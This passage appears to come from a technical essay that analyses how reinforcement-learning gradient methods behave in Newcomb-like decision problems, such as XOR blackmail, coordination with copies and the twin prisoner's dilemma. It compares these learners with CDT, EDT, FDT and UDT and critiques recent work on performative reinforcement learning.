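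MacDermott and colleagues identify the part of FDT responsible for this. The agent has to both choose a policy instead of an action and stop conditioning on what it sees. If it chose a policy but still conditioned on the full box, it would two-box. FDT's special notion of dependence isn't needed, since an "updateless CDT", which intervenes on the policy in an ordinary causal model, also one-boxes. To build this causal model, they suggest assigning decision rules to agents at random and recording the results.

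A learner that tries out nearby policies is running this experiment. It earns 9.2 on average with $q=0.6$ and 8.2 with $q=0.4$, so the estimated slope is 5, which is correct for $q=0.5$. The comparison has to include the rounds with an empty box, because in rounds with a full box $q=0.6$ earns only 12 on average while $q=0.4$ earns 13 by taking both boxes more often.

Plain REINFORCE learns about $q$ only from rounds with a full box, and its estimate averages $-5q$, the partial gradient. A learner that starts at $q=0.5$ therefore drifts towards two-boxing, and its reward falls from 8.75 to 5. The drift slows as full boxes become rarer, but rounds with an empty box don't reverse it, because the agent makes no choice about a full box in those rounds. Crediting the predictor's sampled run adds the missing response term, $10-5q$, which is the average reward with a full box minus the average reward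 with an empty one.

### Slow progress near the best policy

The total derivative shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches 1. The ex ante value can also be written as $J(q) = 10 - 5(1-q)^2$, so an agent that two-boxes on one full box in ten still earns 9.95. An agent that two-boxes on 1% of full boxes gains 5 about 1% of the time, but it also finds the box empty 1% of the time and loses 5, so the gain and the loss almost cancel.

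A learner therefore approaches the best policy slowly. If it adjusts $q$ through a logistic function and has exact gradients, going from $q=0.5$ to $q=0.99$ takes about 24 times as many small updates as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem with the same payoffs. With noisy gradient estimates, it may be hard to tell whether changing $q$ further would still help.

This near-cancellation happens only because of the particular payoffs. With $M$ in the large box and $m$ in the small one, the total derivative is $M - 2mq$, which is still 998,000 at $q=1$ when the boxes hold a million and a thousand. If the small box holds more than half as much as the large one, the best policy is a mixture. With 10 and 8, for example, the learner should one-box on a full box with probability 0.625, which earns 11.125, compared with 10 for always one-boxing. A version of UDT restricted to definite outputs could earn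 at most 10.

If the predictor has seed access, it shows a full box only to an agent that is about to one-box, so the mixture has no advantage. With 10 and 5 in the boxes, $J(q) = 5 + 5q$, which has a slope of 5. Plain REINFORCE estimates the slope as +10 because it counts the 10 from one-boxing but doesn't subtract the 5 that the agent would have earned otherwise. The estimate has the right sign, so the learner one-boxes.

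But it does so only because the rewards are positive. If we subtract 20 from every reward, the best policy stays the same, but one-boxing on a full box now brings −10. REINFORCE's estimate is then −10, and the learner moves towards two-boxing. Adding or subtracting a constant is normally harmless because the weights on the agent's actions average to zero. Here they don't, because the agent never sees a full box in the rounds when it would have taken both.

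### A letter that comes for two reasons

The same flaw is more harmful in XOR blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein devised the first version, in which an AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it \$150 million. The system receives a message from a researcher who has read its source code and is known to be honest.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of the problem in which a house may have termites, which would cost the owner \$1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it does and predicts what the owner would do on receiving a certain letter. The owner then receives this letter, which demands \$1,000 and explains that the predictor sends it if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR", short for "exclusive or", means "exactly one of the two" in logic.)

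An EDT agent reasons that if it pays, the house must be sound, and if it refuses, the house must be infested. Paying is much better news, so it pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't affect the termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because the output of its decision function affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

Let the chance of termites be 0.01 and let $y$ be the probability that the agent pays on receiving the letter. If the predictor has seed access, it knows which way the agent's random draw will go, and

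$$J(y) = -10{,}000 - 990y, \qquad \frac{dJ}{dy} = -990.$$

The 10,000 is the average damage from termites, which no policy can reduce. The 990 is the average payment, since the agent pays \$1,000 in the 99% of episodes with a sound house. A learner that follows the total derivative learns to refuse.

Plain REINFORCE's weights, $1/y$ for paying and $-1/(1-y)$ for refusing, cancel the probabilities of the two choices, so each kind of episode contributes a fixed amount to the average:

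| Termites | On a letter, the agent would | Letter sent | Reward | Contribution to plain REINFORCE | Contribution if every draw gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | pay | yes | −1,000 | −990 | −990 |
| No | refuse | no | 0 | none | 0 |
| Yes | pay | no | −1,000,000 | none | −10,000 |
| Yes | refuse | yes | −1,000,000 | +10,000 | +10,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **+9,010** | **−990** |

REINFORCE therefore learns to pay, because the termite losses in the last kind of episode count against refusing. A paying agent has termites just as often, but it gets no letter when it does, so there is no action for those losses to count against. The trained agent receives a letter in 99% of episodes, pays each time, and loses \$10,990 on average, compared with \$10,000 for an agent that always refuses.

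So policy-gradient methods do not always choose as UDT does, even when the predictor has the weights and the random seed. In counterfactual mugging, where the heads episodes contain no action, plain REINFORCE returned the partial gradient. Here it returns neither the partial gradient nor the total derivative, both of which are negative. Seed access is enough in the ordinary Newcomb's problem because the agent makes the same choice, on the same observation, in every episode. When the prediction affects what the agent sees, the algorithm must also credit the draw in episodes where the agent never acts on it. Recording the agent's decision in advance in every episode would be enough, as in counterfactual mugging.

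### How EDT and the gradients count the same losses

EDT and plain REINFORCE both pay here, but they do different calculations:

| What is averaged | Always pay | Always refuse | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses over all episodes (total derivative, UDT, FDT) | −10,990 | −10,000 | −990 |
| Losses in letter episodes, spread over all episodes (plain REINFORCE) | −990 | −10,000 | +9,010 |
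| Losses per letter (EDT) | −1,000 | −1,000,000 | +999,000 |

EDT pays however rare termites are, because every refuser who gets a letter has them. REINFORCE learns to refuse if the chance of termites is below 1 in 1,001, because the payments then outweigh the damage in the letter episodes. Lowering every reward by 10,000 also makes REINFORCE learn to refuse instead of pay, because payers receive far more letters than refusers and so the constant counts against them more often. The same change does not affect EDT's choice.

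A value-based learner matches EDT more closely. After a letter, it estimates an average reward of −1,000 for paying and −1,000,000 for refusing, so it pays. These estimates are accurate, and the learner will never find evidence against them. It mistakes a difference between two groups of letters for an effect of its own choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence, which appeals to self-knowledge, doesn't help EDT here. Even if the agent knows its own inclinations perfectly, the letter and a refusal together still imply termites. An EDT agent will pay unless it is already certain that it will refuse, in which case it can't condition on paying.

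EDT also refuses if it evaluates policies before the letter arrives. From learning that it has a policy of paying, the agent would learn nothing about its house, only that it will lose another \$990 on average. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory updateless EDT, and they think it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. So ordinary EDT pays in XOR blackmail because it conditions on the letter, and an updateless theory can still be evidential.

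The infra-Bayesian update that Aryal and colleagues describe avoids the trouble differently, by keeping the value of branches the agent did not observe. It would record −10,000 for paying, from the termite episodes without a letter, and 0 for refusing. Adding the values from the letter episodes, −990 for paying and −10,000 for refusing, gives totals of −10,990 and −10,000, so the agent refuses. Plain REINFORCE lacks this correction. However, Aryal and colleagues implemented only problems without states, so their experiments don't include a case where the agent sees something before choosing.

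The mixed rule, under which an agent pays Parfit's driver but refuses Omega, agrees with UDT in both of these problems because the full box and the letter both depend on the agent's policy. An agent following the rule would leave the small box behind and refuse the blackmailer.

### A predictor that samples the policy

Now suppose the predictor in XOR blackmail has no access to the seed. It runs the policy once with fresh random numbers and sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the sampled run pays. If the sampled run pays with probability $b$, the letter comes with probability $0.99b + 0.01(1-b) = 0.01 + 0.98b$, and the agent then pays with probability $y$. So

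$$V(y,b) = -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,y\,(0.01 + 0.98b).$$

Setting $b=y$ gives $J(y) = -10{,}000 - 10y - 980y^2$, and

$$\frac{dJ}{dy} = \underbrace{-10 - 980y}_{\text{partial gradient}} + \underbrace{(-980y)}_{\text{response term}} = -10 - 1{,}960y.$$

Both terms favour refusing, because paying costs \$1,000 whenever a letter comes and a greater readiness to pay brings more letters. Plain REINFORCE again follows the partial gradient, because the agent's draw here is independent of the termites once the letter has arrived. At $y=0.5$ its estimate is −500 and the total derivative is −990, so it learns to refuse roughly half as fast as it would by following the total derivative. Value-based learners also refuse, since they estimate that paying is worth exactly \$1,000 less than refusing.

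Self-knowledge does help EDT against this predictor. An EDT agent that knows its own $y$ learns nothing about the house from its choice, so it refuses. But if it considers every value of $y$ from 0 to 1 equally likely, its choice is still evidence about $y$, and therefore about what the sampled run did. After receiving a letter, it puts the chance of termites at about 0.5% if it pays and 2% if it refuses. The expected cost is then about \$6,000 if it pays and about \$19,800 if it refuses, so it pays. REINFORCE refuses in the same situation because it never treats the agent's choice as evidence about the agent's policy.

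### Whether reinforcement learning is causal or evidential

People disagree about which decision theory reinforcement learning resembles. Finnveden (2019), in *Formalising decision theory is hard*, argues that CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT are loose clusters of proposals, and that no formal theory yet gives the right answer in all the standard toy problems. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism, objected that decision theorists take the agent's model of the world as given, whereas a real agent has to learn it. She wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to one-box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money", even though reinforcement learning looks like CDT.

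Finnveden replied that he didn't see why it looked like CDT. He thought that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards without building a model of the world, arrives at EDT's policy in most or all situations. He attributed the same view to Caspar Oesterheld, who had argued the year before that repeating whatever has worked well leads to EDT. Kosoy answered that she meant the form of the agent's model, in which past actions and observations cause the present observation but nothing causes the actions. The agent simply sets them, as in CDT.

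Kosoy and Finnveden could therefore both be right, since she was describing how the agent represents its actions and he was describing what it ends up doing. On what it ends up doing, the calculations give an answer that depends on the predictor:

| | CDT | EDT, unsure of its own policy | Plain REINFORCE, predictor samples the policy | Plain REINFORCE, predictor has the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
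| Newcomb's problem, \$1,000,000 and \$1,000 | two-box | one-box | two-box | one-box |
| XOR blackmail, termites 1% | refuse | pay | refuse | pay |

Both REINFORCE columns use the same algorithm, but it matches CDT when the predictor takes its own sample and EDT when the predictor has the seed. The match with EDT is less reliable because it can fail when termites are rare or when someone adds a constant to the rewards.

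Kosoy's claim about "any" algorithm and Finnveden's about "most or all" situations therefore hold only for some predictors. Bell and colleagues later proved that value-based learners can't settle on one-boxing when the predictor reads the policy and the learners keep exploring. Kosoy drew much the same distinction further down the thread, noting that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. If the predictor responds to probabilities instead, the problem is harder, because the agent would struggle to learn from experience that it does.

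For XOR blackmail, Kosoy did not rely on ordinary reinforcement learning, which she said guarantees little when the environment contains something as complex as the predictor. She proposed an agent that learns incomplete models, each of which describes only part of what happens. One such model holds that termites come with probability 0.01 per round whatever the agent does, and is silent about when letters arrive. It guarantees an agent that refuses an average of at least −10,000. (The 0.01 has to refer to whole rounds, since after a letter the agent's choice reveals for certain whether the house has termites.)

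Abram Demski, another researcher on these problems, asked how this would work, and Kosoy considered the rival model that leads EDT to pay, "if you pay, there will be no termites". The agent's experience never contradicts this model. But the model doesn't predict that a letter will come, so in the worst case no letter ever arrives and the house has termites every time, which means the model guarantees only −1,000,000 a round. Kosoy's agent does at least as well as the best guarantee among the true models it can learn. It can't go on paying, because paying averages −10,990 a round, less than that guarantee. Like the total derivative, her method counts the rounds without letters.

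Kosoy didn't think the method would solve counterfactual mugging, because an agent can't learn from experience that Omega's payment depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed the other way. She suggested letting the agent commit in advance, which would make this dependence observable. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it had learned enough, and Kosoy replied that commitments should expire.

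They also disagreed about predictors that learn from the agent's past choices. In the simplest case, the predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. With 10 and 5 in the boxes, one-boxing gives up 5 now and brings 10 in the next round. An agent should one-box if it values a reward in the next round at more than half of the same reward now, and CDT agrees, because the choice causes the later payment. Kosoy thought a less patient agent should two-box. Demski thought impatience was the wrong explanation if the predictor could already predict well in the first round, because a predictable one-boxer would then earn more from the start.

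All these calculations use rewards that record what actually happened. Oesterheld (2019) instead considers an agent whose overseer scores each action by its expected value. This involves two decision theories, since the agent uses one to maximise its score and the overseer uses one to calculate that score. In XOR blackmail, an overseer who sees the letter and reasons by CDT will give paying a score \$1,000 lower than refusing, even if the predictor has the seed. An overseer who reasons by EDT will give paying a score \$999,000 higher than refusing. A learner that estimates the average score of each action will refuse under the first overseer and pay under the second.

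## Coordination and changing gridworlds: when gradient ascent misses the best policy

In XOR blackmail, learners went wrong because their estimates were incomplete. But a learner can credit every draw, follow the exact total derivative and still end up with a poor policy. Gradient ascent uses only the slope at the current policy, whereas UDT compares all the policies and picks the best one. This is why some starting points led to two-boxing with the three-sample predictor. The same thing can happen in a game where nobody has a reason to exploit a prediction.

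### A game with a copy

An agent and its copy each choose $a$ or $b$. If both choose $a$, each gets 2. If both choose $b$, each gets 1, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. The copy draws from the agent's policy with its own random numbers. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $x$, then

$$J(x) = 2x^2 + (1-x)^2.$$

Write $c$ for the copy's probability of choosing $a$. The expected reward is $V(x,c) = 2xc + (1-x)(1-c)$, and setting $c = x$ after differentiating gives

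$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = \underbrace{3x - 1}_{\text{partial gradient}} + \underbrace{3x - 1}_{\text{response term}} = 6x - 2.$$

The two terms are equal, so plain REINFORCE moves in the same direction as the total derivative, at half the speed. The derivative is zero at $x = 1/3$, where $J$ has its minimum of 2/3. A learner that starts above 1/3 ends up always choosing $a$ and earns 2. One that starts below 1/3 ends up always choosing $b$ and earns 1, even though it gives full credit for the copy's choices. If it always chooses $b$, a small increase in $x$ mostly produces mismatches, so the reward falls from 1 to 0.83 at $x = 0.1$.

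The agent and the copy receive the same input, so both do whatever the algorithm outputs. UDT and FDT therefore compare 2 with 1 and choose $a$. Even Dai's original rule, which chose one output at a time, gets this right. The gradient instead measures the effect of making $a$ slightly more likely, which never moves the agent and the copy from $b$ to $a$ together.

With two actions and one copy, $J$ is always quadratic, so its slope at the even mixture, $x = 1/2$, equals $J(1) - J(0)$. The even mixture is therefore a safe starting point, because the learner first moves towards the better pure policy unless the two have equal value.

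This no longer works with more copies. Suppose the agent has four copies, $a$ gives a reward of 2 if the agent and all four copies choose it and 0 otherwise, and $b$ always gives 1. Then $J(x) = 2x^5 + (1-x)$, and the slope at $x = 1/2$ is $-0.375$. A learner that starts with $x$ below about 0.56 ends up always choosing $b$, which gives half the reward of always choosing $a$.

### Two copies with different labels

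Dai revised his rule in 2010 because of a game in which two copies of an agent must choose differently to win. Omega copies the agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each then picks A or B without talking to the other. They each get \$10 if they pick different letters and nothing otherwise.

Under the original rule, copy 1 looks for the best output on the input "1". Which output is best depends on what the algorithm returns on the input "2", and copy 1's choice doesn't determine that, because the inputs are different. Copy 2 has the same problem. If both treat the options as tied and break the tie alphabetically, both pick A and get nothing. The rule can still succeed if the "mathematical intuition" it relies on happens to predict A on one input and B on the other, but the rule doesn't ensure this.

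Dai explained the change in the comments on *UDT1.01*, the first post in a ten-part series that tries to turn UDT into a workable algorithm. He had often described UDT as finding the best overall strategy and then returning that strategy's output, but under his actual definition, UDT only looked for the best output for the input it received. Because the algorithm accounts for logical correlations between its instances, he had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best strategy, until he found an apparent counterexample.

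The revised rule puts the label aside at first and compares the four possible mappings:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | \$0 |
| A | B | \$10 |
| B | A | \$10 |
| B | B | \$0 |

Two mappings tie for best, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same calculation and break the tie the same way. They therefore choose the same mapping, and each looks up the output for its own label.

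*UDT1.01* explains the difference using game theory. It treats the agent in each possible situation as a separate player in one large game, where all the players want the same thing. The players can still be in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing its move alone, even if they could all gain by changing together. The original rule changes one player's move at a time, while the revised rule chooses all the players' moves together.

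A gradient learner also adjusts its whole policy at once, but only by small amounts. Let $p$ be the probability of choosing A on label 1 and $q$ the probability of choosing A on label 2. Then

$$J(p,q) = 10\big[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\big], \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 10(1-2q), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 10(1-2p).$$

At $p = q = 1/2$ both derivatives are zero, so an exact gradient learner that reaches the even mixture stays there and earns \$5, half of what it could earn. The even mixture is a saddle point because $J$ decreases if $p$ and $q$ rise together and increases if they move apart. A learner whose policy starts out ignoring the labels has $p = q$, and with exact gradients the two probabilities stay equal and converge to 1/2.

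In practice a learner would probably escape. If $p$ and $q$ are themselves the parameters and the step size is 0.01, each update increases any difference between them by 20%. Sampling noise could easily produce a difference of 0.001, which would grow into a perfect division of labour in about 40 updates. So the gradient learner usually solves the game in which Dai's original rule can fail, but it can fail in the game with one copy, which the original rule solves easily.

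The published formula for FDT sets a single output, so it has the same difficulty with the labels. Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred version avoids this difficulty by choosing a whole policy. They left that version out of the main text for simplicity because, as far as they could tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

Whether they are right depends on what counts as an agent. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to show a single agent "1" or "2". The agent then picks a letter, and the predictor pays \$10 only if the agent would have picked the other letter on seeing the other label. The payoffs and the tie are the same as in Dai's example, but the second copy exists only in the predictor's calculation.

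### What it costs to compare every policy

Choosing among whole policies makes the coordination problem easy to state, but solving it takes a great deal of computation. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that receives a series of observations and acts after each possible history. With two possible observations, two possible actions and ten steps, the agent must choose an action for each of 1,023 histories, so there are $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{308}$. A gradient learner needs only 1,023 adjustable probabilities, one for each history.

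No shortcut works in every environment, because an environment can reward exactly one policy and punish all the others. Gradient ascent doesn't help there either. Such an environment could sample the agent's response to every history and give a reward of 1 only when all the responses are right. A learner that starts by choosing each response with equal probability would then succeed about once in $10^{308}$ rounds. Its total derivative points towards the right policy, but is far too small to use.

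*UDT1.01* concludes that UDT can't become a practical algorithm without further assumptions about the environment. It also objects that the usual statement of UDT puts a huge amount of information about the environment in the prior without explaining where that information came from. In performative reinforcement learning, by contrast, learners have to find out how the environment responds, and the theorems usually assume that a small change in the policy produces only a small change in the environment.

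### Stable policies and optimal policies

Performative reinforcement learning studies agents whose deployment changes their environment. Basu and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves loans by credit score. The bank's approval rate affects how much capital people have, which shifts the average credit score of later applicants. The best threshold for today's applicants may therefore work poorly once scores have shifted.

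In the notation used for the predictor, $V(\pi, f(\pi'))$ is the value of following $\pi$ in an environment that has responded to $\pi'$. A policy is performatively optimal if it maximises $J(\pi) = V(\pi, f(\pi))$. A policy $\pi_S$ is performatively stable if

$$\pi_S \in \arg\max_\pi V(\pi, f(\pi_S)),$$

so that no other policy would do better in the environment that $\pi_S$ has produced.

Stability is very close to ratifiability. A stable policy takes only the best available actions in the states it reaches, because otherwise switching to a better action would raise its value in the same environment. Conversely, a policy that is ratifiable in every state is stable, because in a fixed environment a policy is optimal if no state offers a better action than the ones it takes. The two conditions differ only in states the policy never reaches, where a stable policy can do anything. Bell and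 colleagues' results on ratifiable policies are therefore about much the same policies as the performative literature on stability.

We learn very little about a policy's value from its stability. In the game with one copy, always choosing $a$ is stable and optimal, but always choosing $b$ is also stable. Choosing $a$ a third of the time is stable too, because both actions then earn 2/3, even though it is the worst policy in the game.

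### A gradient with three terms

Most algorithms for performative reinforcement learning look for stable policies. Basu and colleagues, in work first released in December 2025 and revised in February 2026, aim for an optimal one. Their performative policy gradient theorem gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Big[ A(s_t,a_t)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t) + \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\big) + \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t) \Big].$$

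$s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. $P_\theta$ gives the transition probabilities and $r_\theta$ the rewards, and both depend on the policy. The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The terms with $\log \pi_\theta$, $\log P_\theta$ and $r_\theta$ are, respectively, the ordinary policy gradient, the transition term and the reward term already applied to Newcomb's problem.

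Taken literally, the formula is flawed because its transition term always averages to zero, even when the policy affects the transitions. The term multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ by the advantage, which depends on the current state and action but not on the next state. For a given state and action, $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta$ averages to zero over the possible next states, so the term needs a weight that depends on the next state, such as that state's value. PePG, the algorithm that Basu and colleagues build on the theorem, seems to avoid the problem because it estimates the advantage from the rewards that actually followed, which do depend on the next state.

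Basu and colleagues describe PePG in their abstract as converging to performatively optimal policies, but the theorems promise less. They require bounded rewards, and they require smoothness: the rewards, the transition probabilities and the derivatives of both can change at most in proportion to the change in the policy. Under these assumptions, with enough updates, the best policy that the algorithm visits comes within

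$$\epsilon + O\!\left(\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

of the optimum. More updates make $\epsilon$ as small as one likes, but they don't reduce the other part. $C$ is the coverage, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy takes some action in some state and how often the learner does.

The remaining error can be very large. According to one of the lemmas behind the theorem, a policy with zero gradient can fall short of the optimum by up to

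$$\frac{1+C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\big(L_r + L_P R_{\max}\big),$$

where $L_r$ and $L_P$ measure how strongly the rewards and transitions respond to the policy, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in size. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and the smallest possible coverage, $C = 1$, this is $200(L_r + L_P)$. The values of any two policies differ by at most 20, so the bound excludes nothing unless $L_r + L_P$ is below 0.1.

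For a narrower class of environments, with transitions from an exponential family, Basu and colleagues reduce the remaining error to about $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. But no policy can earn more than that, so if rewards are never negative, every policy is that close to the optimum.

The game with one copy shows why some such error has to remain. Its rewards, $2x$ for $a$ and $1-x$ for $b$, are linear in the policy and satisfy the smoothness assumptions. Yet a learner that starts below 1/3 ends up with a reward 1 below the optimum, however long it trains. Basu and colleagues suggest that an error of this kind may be inherent in performative reinforcement learning, but they note that it disappears if the environment's response to the policy fades over time.

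### The gridworld experiment

Basu and colleagues tested PePG on a benchmark from earlier work, an 8 × 8 grid in which two agents share control of one character. One agent, the learner, proposes a direction in each cell, and the other can accept or override it. The second agent adapts to the learner's policy but uses a different map, on which each cell has a 70% chance of matching the learner's. The penalty is 0.5 for a step onto a hazard, 0.01 for a step onto an ordinary cell, and 0.05 for each override.

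They compared PePG with two algorithms that seek stable policies. RPO-FS uses repeated retraining, and MDRR does too but combines data from several past deployments. Each algorithm ran for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds:

| Algorithm | Average value reached | Change between iterations |
|---|---|---|
| PePG | about 18 | around $10^{-2}$ |
| PePG with a bonus for randomness | about 11 | around $10^{-2}$ |
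| MDRR | no notable improvement | mostly $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| RPO-FS | near 0 | below $10^{-14}$ |

The last column measures how far the frequencies of states and actions moved from one iteration to the next. By that measure, RPO-FS had settled on a stable policy, as it was designed to, but the policy was poor. PePG was still changing at the end. It took slightly less computing time per iteration than RPO-FS and about half as much as MDRR.

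The reported values look too large for the listed costs. Each step can change the total by at most 0.55, even if overrides count against the learner. The experiment used $\gamma = 0.9$, so a discounted total can't exceed 5.5 in magnitude, whatever the sign convention. A value of 18 must be on some other scale, which makes the gap between the algorithms hard to interpret.

The test also favoured PePG in one respect, because MDRR is designed for environments that adjust gradually and Basu and colleagues deliberately used one that responds at once. They compared the algorithms with each other and not with the best possible policy, so the experiment can't show how close PePG came to the optimum.

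### Removing the trap with a bonus for randomness

The method that Chen and Huang published in October 2025 estimates the gradient by comparing nearby policies, so unlike PePG it needs no derivatives of the environment. In each iteration, it makes these comparisons along a set of random directions and averages the resulting estimates. It then takes a small step towards the policy that, in each state, puts nearly all its probability on the action with the largest estimated gradient.

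Chen and Huang also change the objective, by adding a bonus with weight $\lambda$ for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's choices are. They assume that the environment responds smoothly to the policy and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. If $\lambda$ is large enough compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy, any policy at which the gradient gives no direction of improvement is optimal. Their method then gets within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the optimum, and the number of policy evaluations it needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$.

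This is a real guarantee of global optimality, but for the reward plus the bonus. In the game with one copy, the new objective is

$$J_\lambda(x) = 2x^2 + (1-x)^2 - \lambda\big[x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\big],$$

whose second derivative is $6 - \lambda/(x(1-x))$. When $\lambda$ is at least 1.5, this is never positive, so $J_\lambda$ has a single peak and ascent finds it from any starting point. At $\lambda = 1.5$ the peak is at about $x = 0.91$. The policy there earns 1.66, not counting the bonus. A designer could then turn the bonus off, and the learner would climb the rest of the way to always choosing $a$.

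Chen and Huang's general condition is more conservative. With this game treated as a single round and distances measured as Euclidean, it requires a $\lambda$ of about 9. The best policy for that objective chooses $a$ only 53% of the time and earns 0.79, less than the agent would get in the trap.

Turning the bonus off afterwards doesn't always work either. In the game with four copies, the bonus removes the trap when $\lambda$ is about 3.3. The only peak is then at $x = 0.46$, where the policy earns 0.58. Without the bonus, the learner needs $x$ to be at least 0.56 to reach the better outcome, so from 0.46 it moves down to always choosing $b$.

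Chen and Huang report that their method did better than repeated retraining in a simulation, whether or not the bonus was counted. The theorem covers only the version with the bonus. If $\lambda$ is too small to satisfy the condition, the theorem still limits how far such a policy can be from optimal, but the limit grows with the environment's sensitivity.

### When the environment responds abruptly

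An environment may also respond abruptly, as Alice does when she decides whether to lend to Bob's robot. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies how much stability a learner can still achieve without the smoothness assumption.

Without smoothness, a stable policy may not exist. Suppose that in Death in Damascus, Death reads the agent's probability $x$ of staying in Damascus and goes to the city where the agent is more likely to be, choosing Damascus if the two are equally likely. When $x$ is at least 1/2, Death is in Damascus and the agent should always flee. When $x$ is below 1/2, Death is in Aleppo and the agent should always stay, so no value of $x$ is best in the environment it produces.

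Mandal therefore lets the learner use a mixture of policies, drawing one at the start of each episode. The environment responds to the drawn policy, not the mixture. Suppose the agent uses $x = 0.5$ in half the episodes and $x = 0.49$ in the other half. Death is then in each city half the time, and the agent earns 4.95 on average. Always staying or always fleeing would have earned 5 in the same episodes, so the mixture is within 0.05 of being stable.

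To find such mixtures, Mandal uses a rule known as Hedge. After each round, the learner multiplies the probability of each action in each state by

$$\exp\big(\eta\, w(s)\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action in the current environment, $w(s)$ is how often the policy visits the state, and $\eta$ is a step size. The learner's final mixture gives equal weight to all the policies it has used. Mandal proves that this mixture becomes locally stable whatever the environment does, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

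"Locally stable" means that no small change to the policies would improve the average reward with the environments held fixed. For a single policy, this means the partial gradient gives no direction of improvement. So the theorem holds for any predictor, but it doesn't bring the learner any closer to UDT. Against the Newcomb predictor that fills the box when the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 1/2, Hedge moves steadily to two-boxing and earns 5, although an even mixture would earn 12.5.

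Mandal also defines global stability, which compares the mixture with every alternative policy, not only with small changes to it. A game called the survival chain shows the difference. The agent must get through $H$ steps to earn any reward. At each step, one of two actions is safe and the other ends the game with probability $2\epsilon$. The game has two versions, each with a different action that is safe at every step. The environment always picks the version in which the agent's policy does worse.

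Suppose there are ten steps, $\epsilon = 0.25$, and the agent uses policies that mix actions almost evenly and produce each version half the time. It survives about 5.6% of the time. No small change improves this, because favouring one action helps in one version exactly as much as it hurts in the other. But in the same episodes, a policy that took the same action at every step would have survived about half the time, since it would have been completely safe in one version. The agent gains only by changing its choices at all ten steps together, much as Dai's two copies had to settle their choices together.

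Mandal proves that every mixture in the survival chain falls short of global stability by at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\min\{1, \epsilon^2H^2\},$$

so no algorithm can guarantee global stability in every environment. If the transition probabilities always stay within a distance $\epsilon_P$ of some fixed set of values, a version of Hedge without the weight $w(s)$ comes within about $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$ of it. The rewards can still respond to the policy in any way.

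According to Mandal, a learner that sees only sampled episodes cannot avoid some error proportional to $\epsilon_P$. The proof covers only learners that have seen at most $K/(24\epsilon_P^2)$ episodes, where $K$ is the number of actions. With 20 actions and $\epsilon_P = 0.1$, that is 83 episodes. A learner with more data might do better in a given problem, but the limit in the survival chain holds for any amount of data.

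Even a globally stable mixture can be a bad one. Mandal's test evaluates each alternative policy in the environments the mixture produced, without accounting for how the environment would respond to that alternative, so two-boxing passes the test perfectly in Newcomb's problem.

### Starting in the right place

Of these methods, only Chen and Huang's has been proved to reach the best policy, and the proof is for an objective that includes the entropy bonus. When the objective is the reward alone, exact gradient ascent reliably finds the best policy if $J$ has a single peak and no flat stretches, as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that fills the box with probability $x$. Otherwise the learner has to start in a region from which ascent leads to the best policy.

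A designer can improve the odds of finding the best policy by training several times from random starting points and keeping the policy that earns the most. In the game with one copy, training from a uniformly random start misses the best policy a third of the time, but the chance that five independent starts all miss it is 1 in 243.

Restarting becomes much less effective as the policy has to handle more situations. If the agent plays ten separate games of this kind, each with its own observation and its own random starting probability, a single run reaches the best policy in all ten only 1.7% of the time. With fifty games, about one run in 640 million would.

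## The prisoner's dilemma between twins: dependence without a response

In the coordination game with a copy, the partial gradient and the response term always agreed. In the prisoner's dilemma they have opposite signs. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the agent's rewards are:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

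Defecting earns the agent 2 more if the other player cooperates and 1 more if the other player defects. But two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors only 1 each.

In the twin version, the other player reasons exactly as the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares put the twins in separate rooms, where neither can influence the other. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. A CDT agent defects because its action has no effect on the twin's. According to Soares and Fallenstein, many decision theorists defend defecting even against a perfect copy.

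### One set of weights

Suppose first that both players read their policy from the same stored weights and draw their own random numbers. Let the agent cooperate with probability $x$ and the twin with probability $c$. Then

$$V(x,c) = 3xc + 5(1-x)c + (1-x)(1-c) = 1 - x + 4c - xc.$$
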